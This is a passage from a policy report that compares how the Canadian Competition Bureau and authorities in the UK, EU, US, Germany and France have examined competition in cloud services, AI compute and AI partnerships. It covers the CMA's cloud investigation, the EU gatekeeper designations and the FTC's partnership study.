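In his April 2026 commentary, Schwanen argued that the Bureau should be cautious. He regarded foreclosure through partnerships as speculative, partly because authorities abroad had investigated such deals and decided not to act. He also warned against rigid market definitions, based partly on the US Federal Trade Commission's 2020 case against Meta. The FTC did not mention TikTok when it accused Meta of monopolising social networking, but TikTok had become a formidable rival by the time a court rejected the case.

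His third argument is that breaking up large firms could lose the savings that come with size. He would prefer that a firm controlling an essential input commit to sharing access to it. He recommends a "light touch" for partnerships.

Schwanen suggests that the Bureau regularly survey smaller innovators about the contracts they sign, and look for terms that make it hard for the smaller firm to leave a partnership, such as compulsory use of the larger firm's APIs. He would have the Bureau intervene when there is clear evidence that a firm's products risk becoming so dominant that innovative alternatives can't reach customers.

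Some of his own evidence points to a more immediate problem. He reports that data centres have very little spare capacity, that their owners often reserve space for their own AI work or for long-term clients, and that limited access to compute is a major barrier to using AI in Canada. This leaves a developer with fewer alternatives if a supplier treats it badly, even though a shortage is not itself foreclosure. The Meta case also took about five years, and customers could have waited that long for a remedy if TikTok had not come along.

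The argument for acting early is that some markets are hard to reopen to competition. Salesforce warned that AI markets could "tip" towards a few incumbents. Once customers have built their systems around one provider's cloud and models, they will still have to pay to move even if a court ends an exclusive contract.

Suppose an exclusive partnership saves customers $100 million a year, but has a one-in-five chance of closing the market and costing them $1 billion a year. The expected loss is $200 million a year, twice the saving, so the Bureau should try to stop the deal. If the chance is only one in twenty, the expected loss falls to $50 million and the Bureau should allow it. Waiting also makes more sense if the Bureau could detect the harm and reverse it quickly. Schwanen and Salesforce differ mainly over how likely the harm is and how easily an authority could undo it. A study of contracts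 might settle these points, which voluntary submissions can't.

### What the Bureau did next

The Bureau has kept AI on its agenda without announcing such a study in its annual plans. It made AI the theme of its September 2024 summit, which over 500 people attended (Competition Bureau, 2024). In its *Annual Plan for 2025-2026*, the Bureau listed AI among its focus sectors and promised a new market study without naming the subject (Competition Bureau, 2025).

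In its 2026-27 plan, published in April 2026, the Competition Bureau again listed AI, this time among sectors that support productivity and innovation. The only market study it mentioned was on financing for small and medium-sized businesses. It prioritized investigating conduct and mergers that raise costs or limit choice for Canadians, including in food and housing, and planned new research mainly on affordability.

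The Bureau's next AI-related consultation, held from June to August 2025, was about how businesses use algorithms to set prices. The Competition Bureau (2026) released the results in January. In its November 2025 OECD paper, the Bureau repeated what respondents had said about chips, cloud services and partnerships but added no findings of its own. In its May 2026 note to the OECD, it wrote about consumers in digital markets and did not discuss AI infrastructure or foundation models. The Bureau did not announce a case about AI chips or cloud services in either plan or either OECD paper, but it conducts its inquiries in private and may have one it has not disclosed.

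The minister who would have to approve a study of AI compute belongs to a government that now pays for such compute and is investing in Cohere. The government therefore has a financial interest in both sides of the market the Bureau would study.

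## What other authorities found in market investigations and merger reviews

The Bureau relied on published research and voluntary responses, whereas authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have obtained contracts, accounts and internal documents from companies, often under legal compulsion. These authorities' most detailed findings are about cloud services in general, and they have published much less about AI compute. Most of their reviews of AI partnerships ended without a decision on whether the deal was harmful.

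### The UK investigation of cloud services

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating public cloud services on 5 October 2023, according to the case page for its *Cloud services market investigation*. A UK market investigation resembles a Canadian market study, except that the CMA can order remedies when the investigation ends.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was "not working well", according to the summary of its final decision, published on 31 July. The inquiry group looked at providers' revenue, capacity and new customers, compared their profits with their cost of capital, and asked customers why they stayed or left. It also compared what Microsoft charged rival clouds for software with what Microsoft charged its own customers.

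In 2024, Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) in the UK and the European Economic Area combined, and Google had 5–10%. Even at 30% each, Microsoft and Amazon would add 1,800 to the concentration index used in Canadian merger law (30² + 30²), and Google's share would take the total over the Canadian threshold. The worldwide cloud shares for 2026 give an index of only about 1,350, so the choice of region and services makes a large difference.

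The CMA also found that Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Customers who wanted to switch faced egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a cloud, and had to rework applications built around one provider's features. Many thought that switching was not worth the expense and effort, although some may have stayed because they were happy with their provider.

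The group rejected some complaints. It found that discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending did not harm competition in their current form, and neither did the free credits that large providers give, though it thought credits could become a problem if they grew. According to the decision, UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and if prices were 5% too high, they overpaid by about £500 million. The 5% is an illustration, and the group did not estimate the actual overcharge.

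### Microsoft's software prices

The CMA's finding about Microsoft's software prices is the closest to the Bureau's reasoning about margin squeezes. Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, and want to run them in the cloud. Amazon and Google have to buy these products from Microsoft, which competes with them through its own cloud, Azure. The CMA found that Amazon and Google sometimes paid more for the products than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers.

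Suppose Amazon pays £12 for a licence that costs an Azure customer £10. Amazon then has to run its servers for £2 less than Microsoft just to match its total price. In some cases Microsoft did not license a product to rivals at all, or did not let customers use licences they already owned on another cloud.

The CMA estimated Amazon's and Google's profit margins on the affected services and found them consistent with partial foreclosure, in which a rival stays in the market but competes less effectively. It accepted that margins could not settle the question, and it also relied on the prices themselves and on how much more customers used some of these products on Azure than on the other two clouds. An authority with access to these records can test the kind of argument the Bureau could only set out in theory. However, the input in this case was software, and the affected rivals were two of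 the largest companies in the world.

### What the CMA did about it

The inquiry group left the remedies to the CMA's board and recommended investigations into whether Microsoft and Amazon should have "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. That status would let the CMA set binding rules for each firm.

The CMA's board took a softer line in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March. It welcomed changes that Microsoft and Amazon had offered and put off a decision on cloud status. Both companies gave UK customers 180 days to move their data out free of charge when they switch, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. They also agreed to charge no more than cost when a customer moves data between clouds it uses side by side, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

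The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it decided to open an SMS investigation into the company's business software. The investigation began on 14 May 2026, and the regulator planned to issue formal information notices and interview customers, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft the status. If it goes ahead, it wants to look early at how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). Microsoft disagreed with the proposal, saying its products were open and worked with other products. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

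The CMA also reported in October that both firms had cut switching fees but could do more. It is keeping a full SMS investigation of cloud services under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). According to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the agency asked cloud developers on 19 November for evidence about two technical obstacles: the management of users' identities and access rights, and Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. Stanciuc reports that the next update is due in spring 2027.

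### The EU makes Amazon and Microsoft gatekeepers

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" for cloud services under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and a third into whether the Act suits the cloud sector, according to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). A gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of rules, even without a finding that it abused its position.

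Neither Amazon nor Microsoft met the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission nevertheless took the preliminary view that both were important gateways between businesses and their customers, in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), issued on 25 June. TMTPost's Chinese news report *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* says the Commission pointed to their lasting lead, their large customer bases and the cost of switching.

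The European Commission confirmed the designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026. Amazon said it would appeal and called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. The companies have six months to comply, until early June 2027, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla*. The rules limit self-preferencing and require interoperability and data portability, according to Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*. The Act also stops a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which could protect a model developer that rents servers from a rival.

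### How far the cloud findings apply to AI compute

A provider with 30–40% of cloud services does not necessarily have the same share of the AI compute available to rent. The CMA found that customers could not substitute servers with AI chips for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that those servers had few customers, mostly AI developers. It described Microsoft, Amazon and Google as strong in AI compute and other cloud providers as much weaker. None of its three findings of harm was that a provider had overcharged a model developer or stopped supplying one.

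The findings on switching also matter less for training a model than for selling one. Suppose egress costs five cents a gigabyte. A developer moving 100 terabytes of training text would pay about $5,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run. A bank with 20 petabytes of records would pay about $1 million, plus the cost of rebuilding its applications. The bank is much more likely to stay where its data is and choose from the models available there. This supports Salesforce's argument to the Bureau about customers locked into one cloud, but has little bearing on start-ups' difficulty getting enough GPUs.

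The two authorities differed on how much AI matters to cloud competition. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of provider, though it expected that to change. Eleven months later, according to TMTPost, the Commission considered AI tools and partnerships decisive in businesses' cloud purchases, and thought that much of the growth from AI stayed within Amazon's and Microsoft's ecosystems. They may have differed partly because they were answering different legal questions, but the market had also changed. If the Commission is right, a provider's lead in ordinary cloud services helps it sell AI, and its AI partnerships help it keep cloud customers.

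### Inside three US partnerships

The best evidence on partnerships comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without suspecting anyone of a violation. FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025. Because the agency may not disclose companies' confidential commercial information, the public version describes many of the deals' terms only generally.

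The cloud providers had received substantial equity or rights to a share of revenue. Some also had consultation rights, a degree of exclusivity, or some control over the developer's decisions. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. For example, if a provider invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the provider's servers, most of the investment returns to the provider as sales. The provider keeps its stake, and other cloud providers can compete for only the remaining $1 billion.

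The FTC staff said the deals could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it costly for the funded developer to change clouds, and give the investor sensitive information that its competitors lack. Salesforce had raised similar concerns with the Bureau about lock-in and information, but the FTC staff could read the contracts. They still did not find that any of these harms had happened or that any deal was illegal.

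All five commissioners voted to release the report. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, mainly from the report's discussion of possible harms. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later, when the US administration changed.

Schwanen writes, without giving a source, that the FTC has since "backed away" from investigating these partnerships further. This is only partly right. The study did not lead to a public case against any of the three deals in the months that followed. But Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the FTC under Ferguson was continuing a broad investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud services, software licensing and AI. In February 2026 it reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors. The FTC also did not clear the partnerships, since a section 6(b) study ends with a report and the agency can still bring a case later.

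### Why the UK and German merger reviews ended

Schwanen argues for caution partly because foreign authorities decided not to act. The UK and German reviews support this argument less than they seem to, because nearly all of them ended when the authority found that it lacked jurisdiction.

| Deal | Authority and date | Why the review ended | Ruled on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft invested | No |
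| Microsoft–Mistral | UK, May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence | No |
| Microsoft–Inflection | UK, September 2024 | The deal was a merger but was unlikely to harm competition | Yes |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the firms' combined share were too small | No |
| Google–Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence | No |
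| Microsoft–Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | The deal was a merger, but Inflection had too little business in Germany | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not since gained control | No |

Microsoft–Inflection in the UK was the only one of the seven in which an authority ruled on the effect on competition. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, including its co-founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor in both chatbots and model development, reasoning that would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

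The Microsoft–OpenAI review took more than a year. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, but a new review required that influence to have increased to control, and the CMA concluded that it had not. It warned that its decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health". The European Commission, whose merger rules also depend on control, had concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

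A Canadian review might well reach the question of harm more often. The commissioner can challenge a merger of any size, so low local sales would not end a case as they did in Germany. But the proposed Canadian test of material influence is close to the British one, and a small stake like Microsoft's in Mistral would probably not meet it either. The UK's rules may change, as the government is consulting on how to clarify which deals the CMA can review, according to the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026).

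### Chips and data

France's Autorité de la concurrence issued one of the earliest official opinions on competition in generative AI, on 28 June 2024. It went further than the Bureau on chips, raising concerns about developers' dependence on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, and about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. An opinion is advisory and does not establish that a company broke the law.

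The French authority also suggested that the European Commission consider gatekeeper status for cloud services that provide access to AI models. The December 2026 designations partly achieve this, since Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to models through their clouds.

In December 2024 the Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among GPUs. It had considered whether Nvidia could make its chips work less well with competing software, and concluded that customers would still have good alternatives. The Commission did rule on harm, but the deal involved a small software company, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether Nvidia treats buyers of its chips fairly.

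Enforcement over data has focused on Google. In March 2024 the French authority fined it €250 million for breaking commitments to news publishers, partly because it had used their content to train its chatbot without telling them. The European Commission opened a related case in December 2025. It is investigating, among other things, whether Google gains an unfair advantage by using YouTube videos for its own models while barring rival developers from training on them. Of all these cases, this one is closest to the Bureau's concern that large firms already hold data that newcomers can't get.

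### What Canada has endorsed

On 23 July 2024 the European Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the US Department of Justice issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They saw risks in concentrated control of inputs such as chips, compute and data, in large firms extending their market power into AI, and in partnerships that let those firms steer or absorb potential competitors. They favoured fair dealing, interoperability and choice.

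Canada did not sign. The first two concerns closely match those in the Bureau's discussion paper, but the third gives partnerships more weight than the Bureau gave them.

The Bureau did take part in the G7 competition summit in Rome that October. The summit's communiqué made much the same points as the joint statement, including that partnerships could help incumbents avoid competition, and added principles on fair access, innovation, transparency and accountability. Canada has therefore endorsed a warning about partnerships, but neither document creates legal duties or contains findings about any company. The joint statement's signatories had not yet finished the cloud investigation, the FTC study or most of the merger reviews when they issued it.

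| Authority | Evidence used | Main concern | Action taken | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: CMA, cloud | Company data, prices, profits and customer evidence | Switching barriers and Microsoft's licensing | Company commitments; software investigation | Microsoft decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| UK: CMA, partnerships | Merger reviews | Influence over AI developers | One deal cleared; four outside its powers | Reviews closed |
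| EU: European Commission, cloud | Market investigations | Amazon and Microsoft as gateways for business | Both designated as gatekeepers | Compliance due in June 2027; Amazon to appeal |
| US: FTC, partnerships | Compelled company records | Lock-in, access to inputs and sensitive information | Staff report | Study complete; no finding of illegality |
| Germany: Bundeskartellamt | Merger reviews | Whether deals fell under merger law | Found no jurisdiction in two reviews | Reviews closed |
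| France: Autorité de la concurrence | Sector inquiry | Dependence on Nvidia; access to data | Advisory opinion | Opinion complete |
| Canada: Competition Bureau | Published research and 28 voluntary submissions | Control of inputs by firms that also compete in AI | Discussion paper and consultation report | No AI compute study or case announced |
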